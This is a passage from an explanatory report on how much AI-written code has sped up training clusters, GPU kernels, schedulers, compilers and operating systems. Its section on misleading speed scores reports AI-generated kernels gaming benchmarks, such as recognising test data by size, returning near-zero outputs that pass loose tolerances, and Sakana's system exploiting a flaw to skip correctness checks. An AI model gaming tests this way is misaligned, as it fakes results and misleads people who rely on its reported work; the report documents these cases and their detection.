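effective training time ratio = training time ÷ (training time + checkpoint time + recovery time)

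According to *FFTrainer* (2025), GPU failures alone will probably stop a cluster with tens of thousands of GPUs about every three hours. NVIDIA's communication library waits ten minutes by default before it treats a GPU as unresponsive, and reconnecting 2,048 GPUs can take another 17 minutes. Those two delays alone would reduce the share of time the cluster spends running to 180 ÷ (180 + 27), or 87%. Loading the checkpoint takes several more minutes, and the GPUs also have to repeat the work they did after saving it.

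Google has already removed most of this delay. It trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 TPUs in different data centres. When some chips failed, the rest continued within tens of seconds, instead of waiting ten minutes or more for replacements as before. Training then ran at about 97% of normal speed until the failed part returned. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the chips spent 93.4% of the run calculating. About half of the remaining time went to rare cases in which the chips couldn't continue this way. Perfect recovery software would therefore have made the run at most 1.07 times as fast.

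Part of that success comes from hardware. Google's largest Ironwood system has 9,216 TPUs controlled by 2,304 host computers. If each host worked 99.9% of the time and failures were independent, all of them would be working at once only 10% of the time. Google connects groups of 64 TPUs through optical switches, so it can replace a group containing a broken host with one from elsewhere in the system. In an example from Jouppi and colleagues, four jobs with 2,048 TPUs each leave 16 of the system's 144 groups as spares. Those spares contain 11% of the chips, which are idle unless smaller jobs can use them.

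Some faulty chips keep running but return wrong numbers, which is called silent data corruption. Google expected this to affect its training about every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023). Google repeated calculations exactly to find the faulty chips, and its Ironwood chips now have built-in circuits that test their arithmetic units.

Problems that appear only at full size are hard to find by trial and error. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a training run on 504 B200 GPUs in which storage became too slow at about 60 servers, although tests on two to four servers had not shown the problem. An AI tuning such a system could not rely on small experiments, and every full-size experiment would use chips that could otherwise be training.

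### Delays in serving

When a company serves a finished model, the main processor chooses which requests to process next and starts the work on the GPUs. *Blink* (2026) cites measurements in which this scheduling took up to half of the total response time on fast chips. Where it takes half, eliminating it would make responses twice as fast.

Slow languages and operating systems are most likely to matter in this part of an AI system. If Linux interrupts the scheduling program, or Python takes too long to prepare the next step, the GPU sits idle. DeepSeek found that Python's checks before each GPU kernel took tens or hundreds of microseconds, and it reduced them to less than one microsecond by generating compiled code. If a model needed 100 GPU kernels per token and lost 20 microseconds on each (invented figures), it would lose 2 milliseconds per token, which is about how long an H100 needs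 to read the weights and cache for one token of Cohere's model.

However, developers can reduce this overhead in several ways. Newer versions of vLLM and SGLang prepare the next step while the GPU is still working on the current one. An engine can also use fewer GPU kernels. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), most layers need only 11 to generate a token. Faster main processors also help, though less than one might expect from the figure of one half. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) cites a study in which faster processors reduced this overhead by 10 to 29% and response times by up to 14%.

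Computing time is also lost when GPUs wait for requests. *ModelLess* (2026) replayed a week of requests to rarely used AI services, each with its own GPUs. If a service gave up its GPUs after 60 seconds without a request, they would be available for other work 47.8% of the time. Most of that time came in periods of more than an hour, but the median period lasted only 62 seconds, and the service needed each GPU back about 99 times a day. Better software can lend out the GPUs during these periods, but it would recover much less time from a popular chatbot, whose requests arrive more steadily.

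Low demand also makes batches smaller, while at busy times the caches may fill the memory and limit batch size. There seem to be no public measurements of how much capacity large commercial services lose to either problem. The largest known saving in cache memory comes from redesigning the model, which is algorithmic progress. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4's cache is about 2% of the size of a common older design's cache.

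### Chips without work

A job that needs 512 connected GPUs can't start when 600 are free but scattered across a data centre. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) summarises a study of Alibaba's records that found this to be a main cause of idle GPUs. Other GPUs sat idle because their servers had too few free CPUs or because users had reserved them. Better scheduling can help with all three problems, and AI systems have already discovered some useful scheduling rules.

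Google has little left to gain from better scheduling. Wongpanich and colleagues report scheduling goodput above 95% for jobs of every size, so perfect scheduling would add about 5% at most. The scheduler achieves this partly by interrupting medium-sized jobs rather than the largest ones, which take longest to restart.

University clusters have much more slack. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) monitored a research cluster with 319 GPUs and found that half of the jobs used less than 5% of the GPUs' processing units on average. Many small experiments don't need a whole GPU, so several could share one. Those figures are a poor guide to the slack at a company that trains one large model on all its chips.

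A company can also own more chips than it needs. xAI handed Colossus 1, a cluster of over 220,000 chips, over to its rival Anthropic. Tom's Hardware cites reports that the cluster may have had more capacity than users of xAI's chatbot Grok needed. If so, a faster operating system would only have increased the surplus.

### How much could better software recover?

Most of the factor of 4.5 in the worked example comes from communication and waiting, where software has already achieved large gains. A job at NVIDIA's average of 25.1% would run 1.4 to 2 times as fast if it reached the range the company considers healthy, and 2.9 times as fast at Google's 72%. A developer already at 40% could run jobs 1.8 times as fast by reaching 72%, if its model and network allowed it. The published gains came mostly from overlapping communication with arithmetic and correcting settings, and did not require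 a new operating system.

Speeding up one layer can also leave overall performance unchanged. Wongpanich and colleagues note that if the main processor is the bottleneck, faster code on the AI chip does not help.

Little is known about how much slack the leading laboratories have. Google withholds its detailed fleet measurements as proprietary, and outsiders know xAI's figure only from a leaked memo. If one laboratory trains at 11% and another at 40%, the first has 3.6 times as much to gain from better software on the same chips.

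## How much faster has AI made low-level code so far?

Since 2023, AI systems have rewritten sorting routines, cluster schedulers and GPU kernels, and researchers have recorded speed-ups from under 1% to several hundred times. Most of that range comes from differences in the code used as the baseline. AI-written code can run 50 times faster than code that nobody has tuned, but it usually beats specialists' code by between a few per cent and a few tens of per cent. Some of the largest figures came from programs that skipped the work they were supposed to do.

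### Propose, test, time, repeat

Most of these systems use some form of the same loop. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes it for AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google. A person supplies instructions, a working program and an evaluator, which is a second program that scores each attempt. The loop then runs without further help:

1. The system picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt.
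2. A language model proposes a change to the code.
3. The system compiles the new version and tests whether it still gives correct results.
4. A timer scores the versions that pass.
5. The best versions go into the database and can become starting points for the next round.

If the database kept only the fastest programs, it would soon fill up with variations on one idea. AlphaEvolve therefore develops several populations of programs separately, or keeps good programs of different lengths and complexity even if they are slower.

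Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Barbarians at the Gate* that performance work suits this method because the results are easy to check. For example, running a new scheduler on a set of tasks shows whether it finishes them sooner, and a short test can confirm that it scheduled all of them.

However, a program can score well and still be wrong or slow in real use. Tests cover a limited set of inputs, and speed is often measured on a simulator or a recorded workload (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026, *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*).

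### AlphaDev and AlphaEvolve

DeepMind's AlphaDev (2023) learned by trial and error to build routines one processor instruction at a time, and was rewarded when they were correct and fast. It did not use a language model. It found faster routines for sorting a few items, and the compiler project LLVM added them to its C++ standard library. DeepMind reported that sorting became up to 70% faster for short lists but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000 items. The gain is smaller for long lists because a program sorting them uses the new routines only for the smallest pieces.

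AlphaEvolve's early results also show a much larger speed-up in one part than in the whole. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it made a matrix-multiplication routine used in training the Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The gain came from better tiling, the division of a large multiplication into blocks that Leiserson tuned by hand. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the 23% as an average improvement over tiling designed by human experts.

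AlphaEvolve's 23% speed-up of the routine cut total training time by 1%, so by Amdahl's law the routine had taken about 5% of that time. Making the routine a thousand times faster would have cut training time by only about 5%.

AlphaEvolve also wrote a rule for Borg, the system that assigns tasks to machines in Google's data centres. According to VentureBeat, the rule reduces "stranded resources", such as idle processors on a machine that has run out of memory. Google Cloud reports that it recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. That is a lot of machines for a company of Google's size, but it is equivalent to a speed-up of only about 1.007 times.

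The largest of the early speed-ups was up to 32.5%, for an implementation of FlashAttention. AlphaEvolve achieved it by editing low-level GPU instructions that compilers had already optimised and that engineers rarely edit. Google DeepMind also reports that the system cut this kind of tuning from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments, which would help most when a new chip comes out.

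Google DeepMind published an update on 7 May 2026, summarised by Signal and Syntax (2026) and daily.dev. In Google's Spanner database, AlphaEvolve reduced write amplification (the amount of data physically written for each byte of new data) by 20%. It also made software take up 9% less storage. The payments company Klarna, an outside customer, doubled the speed at which it trains a transformer model. Klarna may have gained much more because its training code had more slack than Google's to begin with.

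### Schedulers and server code

Cheng and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, used OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, on research problems in computer systems. One problem involved mixture-of-experts models, in which some experts receive far more tokens than others, so the GPUs that hold them fall behind. The serving system must repeatedly work out how to redistribute the experts among the GPUs. OpenEvolve found an algorithm that computes the new distribution 5.0 times as fast as the best-known baseline.

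That factor applies only to the planning step. If planning took 2% of the running time (an invented figure), making it five times faster would speed up the whole model by 1.6%.

In another study, OpenEvolve planned jobs on cheap cloud machines that the provider can take back at short notice. It saved roughly 30% more money than a strategy developed by experts. Most of the searches took a few hours and cost from a few dollars to a few tens of dollars, using models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and o3. At these prices, tuning would be worth the cost for many more programs.

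Cheng and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound, since different students obtained them without much tuning. But they did most of their testing in simulators. A real system's code is often too long for a language model to read at once, and running the system for every attempt would take far longer. They say that fast, accurate simulators are hard to build for complicated software such as operating systems and databases.

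Google's ECO, described in a 2025 paper of the same name, makes many small repairs to code already in use. This suits programs like the one Kanev examined, whose running time is spread across hundreds of functions. ECO collects performance mistakes that Google's engineers have fixed in the past, such as needless copying of data, and searches the company's code for similar passages. A language model writes a fix, which has to pass tests and human review. Google then measures the effect on its servers. The paper reports more than 6,400 accepted changes and savings equivalent to over 500,000 processor cores in an average quarter. Google doesn't publish the size of its server fleet, so outsiders can't convert this into a percentage.

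### GPU kernels: 48 times faster than PyTorch, 15% faster than experts

Many tests of AI-written GPU kernels use PyTorch's "eager" mode as the baseline. In this mode, PyTorch runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it and usually writes every intermediate result to the GPU's memory. A user can avoid some of this waste with torch.compile, PyTorch's own compiler, which merges operations. Libraries such as FlashAttention avoid much more of it.

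The best-known test is *KernelBench* (2025), in which a model receives a PyTorch program and must write GPU code that does the same thing faster. The tasks have three levels: single operations such as a matrix multiplication, short chains of operations, and complete models (*STARK*, 2025). In the original tests, language models beat eager PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks on average.

Models have improved a great deal since then. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *D2K-Bench*, took 26 tasks from systems such as vLLM, SGLang and FlashAttention. On each task an AI agent had up to 350 turns to write code, run it on a B200 and study detailed measurements. Li and colleagues also timed a PyTorch version and an expert implementation of every task, so it is possible to state the same result against either baseline:

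| Code | Times as fast as PyTorch | Times as fast as expert code |
|---|---|---|
| Expert implementations | 42 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 48 | 1.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 25 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 23 | 0.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra with written expert advice | 59 | 1.43 |

Claude Opus 4.8's code was about 25 times as fast as PyTorch but still much slower than existing expert code. GPT-6 Astra, without any advice, wrote code that was faster on average than the experts' code. The comparison may overstate its advantage, because the experts mostly wrote their code for general use, whereas the agents' code had to handle only the benchmark's 85 combinations of task and data size. Much of the expert code is also public, so the models may have seen it in training.

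The advice in the last row described the experts' ideas without showing their code. One task comes from Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training. The straightforward program changes a matrix of 4,096 by 11,008 numbers five times in a row. The experts combine several of these changes using matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, then apply the result to the large matrix. Multiplying two of the small matrices takes 137 billion operations, while a multiplication involving the large one takes 369 billion. This is algorithmic progress because it gives the same answer, apart from rounding, with fewer operations. D2K-Bench's speed-ups come from both such changes and improvements in implementation efficiency.

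AI agents did much worse in a test on the code that Alibaba runs for its customers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, recorded how much time each operation took on more than 10,000 of Alibaba's AI chips and built a benchmark, Atrex-Bench, from 30 of those operations. Each operation counts in proportion to its share of that time, and a failed operation scores zero. The best of six agents, GPT-5.5, reached 10.7% of the roofline limit. On the typical operation, GPT-5.5's code was 3.06 times as fast as torch.compile's, and Claude Opus 4.7's was 2.29 times as fast. But neither beat the code Alibaba already used on that measure, and Claude Opus 4.7 came closest at 0.99 times its speed.

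The agents were much better at memory-bound operations than at compute-bound ones, which include the operations that take the most time in production. Claude Opus 4.7 typically reached 21% of the limit on memory-bound operations and 0.9% on compute-bound ones.

The two benchmarks disagree partly because Yang and colleagues used older models, tested on a non-NVIDIA chip, and asked for code in FlyDSL, a language that barely appeared in the models' training data. Language models seem to write fast GPU code partly because they were trained on a lot of it, which would help less with a completely new chip or language.

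Yang and colleagues then gave two of the models a library of expert code and advice, and a procedure for profiling each attempt. On three operations, each tested at one data size, the resulting code ran 1.06 to 1.31 times as fast as Alibaba's. For one operation, Qwen3.7-Max had first written plain PyTorch that took about 2.8 milliseconds. With the library, it adapted an expert's example and cut the time to 79 microseconds. This was 35 times as fast as its first attempt, but 1.2 times as fast as the production code a company would be replacing, which took about 95 microseconds. For the attention operation, Alibaba's code reached only 36% of the limit because the data had an awkward size, which left unusual room for a specialised version to be faster.

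NVIDIA's AVO is also meant to improve on expert code. It starts from FlashAttention-4, which at its best is already within a factor of about 1.4 of the B200's peak speed.

### From one operation to a whole model

*LLM4LLM* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured speed-ups on complete language models instead of separate operations. Its system profiles a model while it runs, has an AI rewrite the slowest parts, and accepts a change only if the whole model becomes faster and still gives correct results. Across ten models, the average speed-up over eager PyTorch was 3.91 times on an A100 and 6.98 times on an H100.

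Unusual models raise the averages considerably. On the H100, the four ordinary transformers ran 1.9 to 3.8 times as fast, or about 2.5 times on average. The four Mamba models, which process text with a running summary instead of attention, ran 6 to 33 times as fast. However, Mamba's developers already provide fast GPU code that the eager baseline did not use. When Zeng and colleagues compared the AI's code with that code and with FlashAttention, the AI's was faster in some cases and slower in others.

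In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) estimated what such gains are worth in a model that already uses good libraries. GPT-5.6 wrote code that ran faster on an A100 than the best PyTorch version for 22 of 56 single operations, with a median speed-up of 1.235 times. They then profiled working models and found that operations of this kind took only 9 to 17% of the time in transformers. When these models generated text, 80 to 86% of the time went to matrix multiplication and attention, for which NVIDIA's libraries and FlashAttention already provide fast code.

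In their table, the realistic overall gain for transformers is 1.3 to 2.5%, but this range is based on a success rate and speed-up that they measured on recommendation systems. With the results from the 56 single operations, the gain would be 0.7 to 1.3%. They estimate a gain of 8.6% for a recommendation system, which spends up to 58% of its time on less-tuned operations.

Agarwal and colleagues may be too pessimistic about transformers, because they label the matrix and attention code "already optimal" and assume an AI can't improve it. But AlphaEvolve improved Google's matrix code. If an AI made operations that take up 80% of a transformer's running time 10% faster, the model would run about 8% faster.

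### How speed scores mislead

A small change to the baseline can reverse a benchmark's result. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reran KernelBench with seven recent models on NVIDIA's H200. Under the usual rules, GPT-5.5's code was 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. But those rules leave off TF32, a GPU feature that slightly rounds the numbers in a matrix multiplication so that faster units can process them. A PyTorch user can turn it on with one line of code. With TF32 on and stricter correctness tests, GPT-5.5's code ran at 0.88 times PyTorch's speed, and none of the seven models matched PyTorch on average.

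Differences in the tasks and in the number of attempts help explain the gap between this result and GPT-6 Astra's factor of 48. Many KernelBench tasks consist mostly of a matrix multiplication, for which PyTorch calls one of NVIDIA's tuned libraries. Li and colleagues chose tasks in which an expert's redesign saves a lot of work. They also gave their agents hundreds of turns, while Zhang and colleagues allowed five separate attempts without feedback.

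Some programs get high scores by exploiting the test. One KernelBench task is ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. The standard test uses no negative numbers, so GPT-5.5 wrote code that recognised the test data by its size and returned it unchanged. The code passed with a 374-fold speed-up. Zhang and colleagues caught such tricks by also running the code on the test data multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1.

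Agarwal and colleagues found a loophole in KernelBench, which accepts any number within a fixed distance of the right one (0.01 for 16-bit numbers). In one softmax task the correct results are around 0.0000025, so an array full of zeros passes. One AI-written program filled in only 0.3% of its output and was scored as a 283-fold speed-up. The researchers became suspicious because this operation is memory-bound, and no GPU can read and write the data that fast. Another program was scored as a 1.741-fold speed-up, and they considered it their best result for two days, although its rows added up to 384 instead of 1.

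The most public case came in February 2025, when the Japanese company Sakana AI said its AI CUDA Engineer produced GPU code that ran 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch. (CUDA is NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs.) Outside users found that some of the fastest examples did not work properly, and Sakana acknowledged that its AI had used a flaw in the evaluation program to avoid the correctness check. Zeng and colleagues' comparison of such systems lists the AI CUDA Engineer at 1.21 times PyTorch's speed on KernelBench's second level.

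The AI doesn't need to intend to cheat in any of these cases. The loop keeps whatever code scores highest, and the fastest code that passes a weak test is usually code that skips the work. Longer searches are more likely to find a loophole, so they need a better evaluator.

Timing is another source of error. Three of GPT-5.6's apparent speed-ups disappeared when Agarwal and colleagues timed the code again under cleaner conditions. They also withdrew a real speed-up by mistake because their timer let the GPU sit idle between runs, which slowed its clock. In tests by Zeng and colleagues, an AI-written layer of an image-recognition model ran much faster alone but made the complete model slower. When tested alone, the layer loaded its input from main memory. In the complete model, the previous layer had just produced that input, so it was still in the cache and the new code's way of reading memory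 no longer helped.

*FastKernels* (2026) reports that code with good benchmark scores routinely becomes slower inside vLLM or SGLang. *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) tries to address this by inserting AI-written code into a working serving system, after checking it for correctness and for attempts to game the test.

The type of average also matters. On KernelBench's second level, LLM4LLM's speed-up over eager PyTorch on an A100 has an arithmetic mean of 22 times, a geometric mean of 2.7 and a median of 1.7. A few enormous results can raise the arithmetic mean far more than the geometric mean, which multiplies the results and takes a root.

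NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench avoids weak baselines by also comparing each program with a calculated hardware limit:

score = (baseline time − bound) ÷ (new time + baseline time − 2 × bound)

A program that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. Li and colleagues found that the formula fails when an AI changes the method. The bound is based on the calculation in the PyTorch version, so the faster method for Muon can take less time than the bound. For example, if the baseline takes 10 milliseconds, the bound is 6 and the new program takes 1 (invented figures), the score is −4, even though the program is ten times faster than the baseline. Li and colleagues therefore left this score out of their results.

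### Anthropic's training-code task

Anthropic has asked successive Claude models to speed up a program that trains a small language model. It reports an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. It estimates that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-times speed-up. Anthropic designed the task, ran it and published the results itself.

The starting program uses only ordinary processors (CPUs), so the task doesn't resemble training on thousands of GPUs or TPUs. If a person can make a program four times faster in a working day, the program also had plenty of slack at the start. As with Leiserson's matrix program, much of the gain may come from repeating work that experts have already done elsewhere.

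The rise from 3 to 52 is still good evidence that the models improved quickly at this kind of work. It doesn't show much about how much faster Anthropic could make its own training code, because its engineers have strong reasons to tune that code themselves.

### Gains by type of baseline

The table groups the main results by what the AI's code had to beat. A factor below 1 means that it was slower.

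| Baseline | System and task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard or lightly tuned code** | | |
| PyTorch version of 26 GPU tasks | GPT-6 Astra (Li and colleagues) | 48 times |
| CPU-only training program | Claude, April 2026 (Anthropic) | about 52 times |
| Eager PyTorch, four transformers on an H100 | LLM4LLM (Zeng and colleagues) | 2.5 times |
| PyTorch with TF32, KernelBench | GPT-5.5 (Zhang and colleagues) | 0.88 times |
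| **Expert code or algorithms** | | |
| Best-known method for distributing experts | OpenEvolve (Cheng and colleagues) | 5.0 times, planning step only |
| Expert versions of 26 GPU tasks | GPT-6 Astra (Li and colleagues) | 1.15 times |
| Alibaba's production code, three operations | Two models with an expert library (Yang and colleagues) | 1.06–1.31 times |
| Experts' tiling for a Gemini matrix routine | AlphaEvolve (Google DeepMind) | 1.23 times |
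| **Whole systems in production** | | |
| Gemini training before the change | AlphaEvolve (Google DeepMind) | 1% less training time |
| Google's previous scheduling | AlphaEvolve (Google Cloud) | 0.7% of computing resources recovered |
| Google's existing server code | ECO (Google) | over 500,000 cores saved per quarter; share of fleet unknown |

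## Can AI write operating systems, compilers and languages, and are they faster?

Most AI-written speed-ups so far changed single routines or GPU kernels inside programs that people had built. Rewriting the software stack is a much larger job, and in 2026 several developers had AI systems write whole operating systems and compilers. There is far more evidence about whether such software works than about whether it runs faster than what it would replace.

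### New operating systems

In October 2026 Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distributions CentOS and Rocky Linux, presented Ginux, an experimental operating-system kernel written mainly in the compiled language Rust. According to Linuxiac, Kurtzer set the design, requirements and tests. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, did the programming in a single 11-day task. It produced about 139,000 lines of code and tests, or more than 12,000 lines a day. Omohundro cited an estimate of about nine lines a day for a programmer on a large project.

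Ginux has its own memory management, scheduler, file system and network code, and it runs some Linux programs without changes. It can also start Rocky Linux 10, with Ginux in place of the Linux kernel, to the point where a server would normally be ready for use. To run Linux programs, Ginux has to respond to system calls in the same way as Linux. It covers 375 of them, but only 82 (22%) are complete, while 245 are partly finished and the other 48 are ones it rejects by design. Kurtzer calls it a research prototype and tests it mainly in virtual machines, which simulate a few standard devices rather than the wide variety of real hardware.

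He wanted to find out whether AI agents directed by an experienced developer could build this kind of software quickly. Linuxiac's account contains no speed measurements, and any would be hard to interpret at this stage. An unfinished system call might run faster than the Linux version simply because it handles fewer cases and so has less to check. Ren and colleagues traced much of Linux's slowdown to security measures and new features, and a finished Ginux would need many of the same ones.

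The blog post *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* describes how Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote, in that time, the core of an operating-system kernel organised like the one in Windows. The result started up in an emulator. The sequel, *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II*, gives its length as 5,100 lines, compared with millions in the Windows version, and acknowledges that the headline claim is false if readers take it to mean Windows itself.

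The developers of LiberNT do claim a speed advantage. LiberNT is a free operating system that aims to run programs written for Windows 11. It began as a copy of ReactOS, a volunteer project that has been recreating Windows since the 1990s. Tom's Hardware's *Developer vibe codes Windows 11 alternative operating system* reports that the developers have since replaced the boot loader, the graphics code, the memory manager and, in November 2026, the kernel. AI writes some of the code and people review it. ilsoftware.it's *Windows 11 senza Microsoft* explains that the developers can run the same function on LiberNT and Windows 11, compare the results and correct any differences.

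The developers compared LiberNT with Windows on a Mac with Apple's M3 Pro chip, and LiberNT was faster in 112 of 132 tests. Its results ranged from 28% slower than Windows to over 21 times as fast. The tests covered file caching, memory, threads and locks, and two kinds of disk storage.

These results are weak evidence about Windows on an ordinary PC. CNews' *Выпущена бесплатная версия Windows 11. Она работает на ARM, RISC-V и x86* (2026) notes that Microsoft does not officially support Windows on this Mac, although it can run in a virtual machine. CafeF's *Không cần cài Windows, người dùng vẫn có thể chạy ứng dụng* adds that the tests measured individual components, so they don't show how fast whole applications run.

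A speed-up of more than 20 times on a basic operation may also mean that the two systems were doing different work. For example, Windows normally scans files for malware when programs open them, and a storage test finishes sooner if the system reports success before the data has reached the disk. LiberNT still has limited driver support and can't run all Windows programs, and its developers recommend trying it in a virtual machine or on a spare computer. It may lose some of its speed as they add the missing features.

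### A C compiler and a port to Rust

Compilers are simpler to compare, because anyone can compile the same program with two of them and time the results. In February 2026 Anthropic presented a C compiler that Claude agents had written in parallel. The programs it compiles reportedly run slower than those compiled by GCC, the most widely used free C compiler, even with GCC's optimisations turned off. When Leiserson turned on a compiler's optimisations, his matrix program became 3.3 times faster. If the reports are right, a program like his would take more than three times as long to run when compiled with Anthropic's compiler as with GCC's optimisations turned on.

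Translating C correctly is a different job from producing fast machine code. The rules of C are written down, and large collections of test programs show whether a compiler follows them. To produce fast code, a compiler also needs many separate techniques, such as keeping often-used values in registers, moving repeated calculations out of loops and choosing vector instructions. This fits Hanson's view that good tools depend on thousands of small insights. Most of these techniques are probably described in the models' training data, but the models still have to implement each one and check that it doesn't break any programs. If the tests check only whether compiled programs give the right answers, a model can pass them without implementing these techniques.

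Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, moved from the language Zig to Rust in July 2026. The AI-assisted port reportedly covered 535,496 lines in 11 days. A faithful translation between the two languages should have little effect on speed, because both compile to machine code and normally use LLVM to optimise it. A port of the Zig code also wouldn't change Bun's JavaScript engine, which comes from Apple and is written in C++. Rust's main advantage is that its compiler rejects many memory errors.

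AI translation could bring much larger speed-ups to programs written in slow languages. The recommendation program mentioned earlier became at least a hundred times faster when its programmer rewrote it in C. If an AI can translate half a million lines in under two weeks, companies could afford to translate many programs that spend most of their time in interpreted code. AI models would speed up little, because their Python code mostly calls compiled routines.

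### Torvalds and the page cache

Improving an existing operating system takes far less new code than writing a new one, and the results have been measured better. In October 2026 Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, published eight patches he had developed with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They speed up reading small pieces of a file that Linux already holds in memory.

Linux keeps recently read files in an area of memory called the page cache. It must not reuse a cached page while a program is copying data from it, so each read adds one to the page's counter, copies the data, and subtracts one. A core can change the counter only while no other core has a cached copy of the block of memory that contains it. If many cores are reading the same page, this block keeps moving from one core's cache to another. Copying 16 bytes takes very little time, so during reads that small the cores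 spend most of their time waiting for the counter.

The patches let these reads skip the counter. After removing a page from the cache, Linux now waits for all reads that might still be using the page to finish before it reuses the memory. Other parts of Linux already used this technique, called read-copy-update (RCU). Clubic's *Le créateur de Linux a utilisé Claude Code* reports that with eight threads reading one file, the time Linux spent on each read fell from about 2,950 clock cycles to 725.

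Torvalds measured the total number of reads on his laptop, which has four cores and can run eight threads at once. Linuxiac gives these figures for 16-byte reads from a single cached file:

| Threads | Reads per second before | Reads per second after | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 10 million | 30–33 million | 3.0–3.3 |
| 4 | 9–12 million | 25–26 million | 2.1–2.9 |
| 1 | about 8 million | nearly 9 million | about 1.1 |

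Before the change, eight threads managed only about 1.25 times as many reads as a single thread, so the other three cores added little. Afterwards, eight threads managed about 3.5 times as many. The patches therefore mostly reduced the delays caused by cores waiting for each other, and a program that reads files with one thread gains little.

Torvalds ran these tests with some security protections turned off, and the patches make some reads slower, especially when the data is not yet in memory. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel* also mentions a 23-fold gain in a synthetic benchmark, but Torvalds warned that "no real load" would speed up that much.

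An earlier attempt at the same problem gives a better idea of the effect on ordinary work. In October 2025, Shutsemau, in *[PATCH] mm/filemap*, proposed a method he had developed with Torvalds. Linux would copy up to one kilobyte into a temporary buffer without changing the page's counter, then check whether any page of the file had left the cache in the meantime. If so, it would discard the copy and read the data the old way. With 16 threads reading single bytes, this was 2.8 times as fast as the old way when the threads shared one small file, and 1.1 times as fast when each had its own. Compiling Linux, a real job, took 60.6 seconds instead of 61.3, a saving of 1.2%.

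Other developers found faults in that version. David Hildenbrand warned that Linux might split or reuse a page during the copy, so the program could calculate a wrong address and read garbage. Hugh Dickins pointed out that moving a page to another place in memory bypassed the function that the check relied on. Hildenbrand wanted to delay freeing pages instead, according to a reply by Torvalds (2025) on the Linux mailing list, and the same suggestion appears in another message in the thread.

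Claude Code implemented essentially that idea a year later. Torvalds had also been running his own draft of a solution on his laptop since early 2024. According to Torvalds, quoted in Phoronix's *Linus Torvalds Working On A Hefty Linux Kernel Improvement With Claude Code*, the AI wrote the code, the test programs, a review of open problems and the first draft of the description. He directed the work and ran the measurements. The AI was therefore useful in turning a known idea into working code, but it did not find waste that experts had overlooked.

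People were also still working on the problem while keeping the counter. In June 2026 Ilya Gladyshev proposed a way to update it with less overhead. Andrew Morton (2026), who collects the memory-management patches for Linux, replied with comments from an AI reviewer.

About a week after Torvalds published his patches, Shutsemau, an engineer at Meta, posted a reworked version. He tested it with 64 threads on an AMD workstation processor, using three file systems and a raw storage device, with and without the usual security protections. Phoronix's *Linus Torvalds' AI Code Improved* calls the gains huge, but Shutsemau's version was a request for comments, with some design questions unresolved.

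The patches seem to have missed the next version of Linux, 7.4, which was open to new features from 19 October to 1 November. Phoronix's *539 MM Patches Merged For Linux 7.4 From Optimizations To More DAMON* summarises the memory-management changes that were merged and does not mention these patches.

AI tools are having a larger effect on Linux through bug fixes. Version 7.4 took in a record of about 19,700 changes in two weeks, compared with 16,267 for the previous version. According to TecAdmin's *Linux 7.4 Preview* (2026), Torvalds attributed this partly to developers using AI to find and fix bugs, but said that a person often has to rewrite the patches AI suggests before they are usable.

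### Asking the operating system in English

*An Agentic OS Kernel for Flexible and Enhanced Semantics* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a permanent role in the operating system. Its system, IntentOS, is a modified Linux that addresses the waste when a program needs several system calls to do one thing.

Starting a new program is their main example. A Linux program traditionally does this with two system calls. The first, fork, copies the running program, including the tables that describe its memory. The second, execve, replaces the copy with the new program and discards the copied tables. Wang and colleagues found that copying the tables took 79% of fork's time. A variant called vfork avoids this copying but makes the original program wait, and the waiting took 70% of vfork's time.

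IntentOS breaks system calls into smaller operations that can be combined in new ways. A program sends a request in English, and a language model running outside the operating-system kernel writes a plan that combines the operations. IntentOS checks every operation for permission and unsafe values, much as Linux checks an ordinary system call, so a bad plan should not be able to damage the system.

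The gains were much smaller in complete programs than in isolated tests:

| Task | Time saved in an isolated test | Time saved in a complete program |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a program | up to 69.8% | up to 17.6% (launching background jobs from a command shell) |
| Deleting many files | up to 20.7% | up to 7.0% (the standard deletion command) |

If the best results in the two columns come from comparable cases, Amdahl's law implies that the affected operations took roughly a quarter of the shell's time and a third of the deletion command's. The complete programs ran 1.21 and 1.07 times as fast as on ordinary Linux.

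A third test, which produced the paper's largest figure, measured how much a background file search slows down a web server on the same machine by filling the page cache. IntentOS made the search read through a small, fixed area of memory, which reduced this slowdown by up to 75.5% compared with other ways of running the search. With the full reduction, a 20% slowdown (an invented figure) would shrink to about 5%. Reading data through the small area took up to 11% longer than the standard method.

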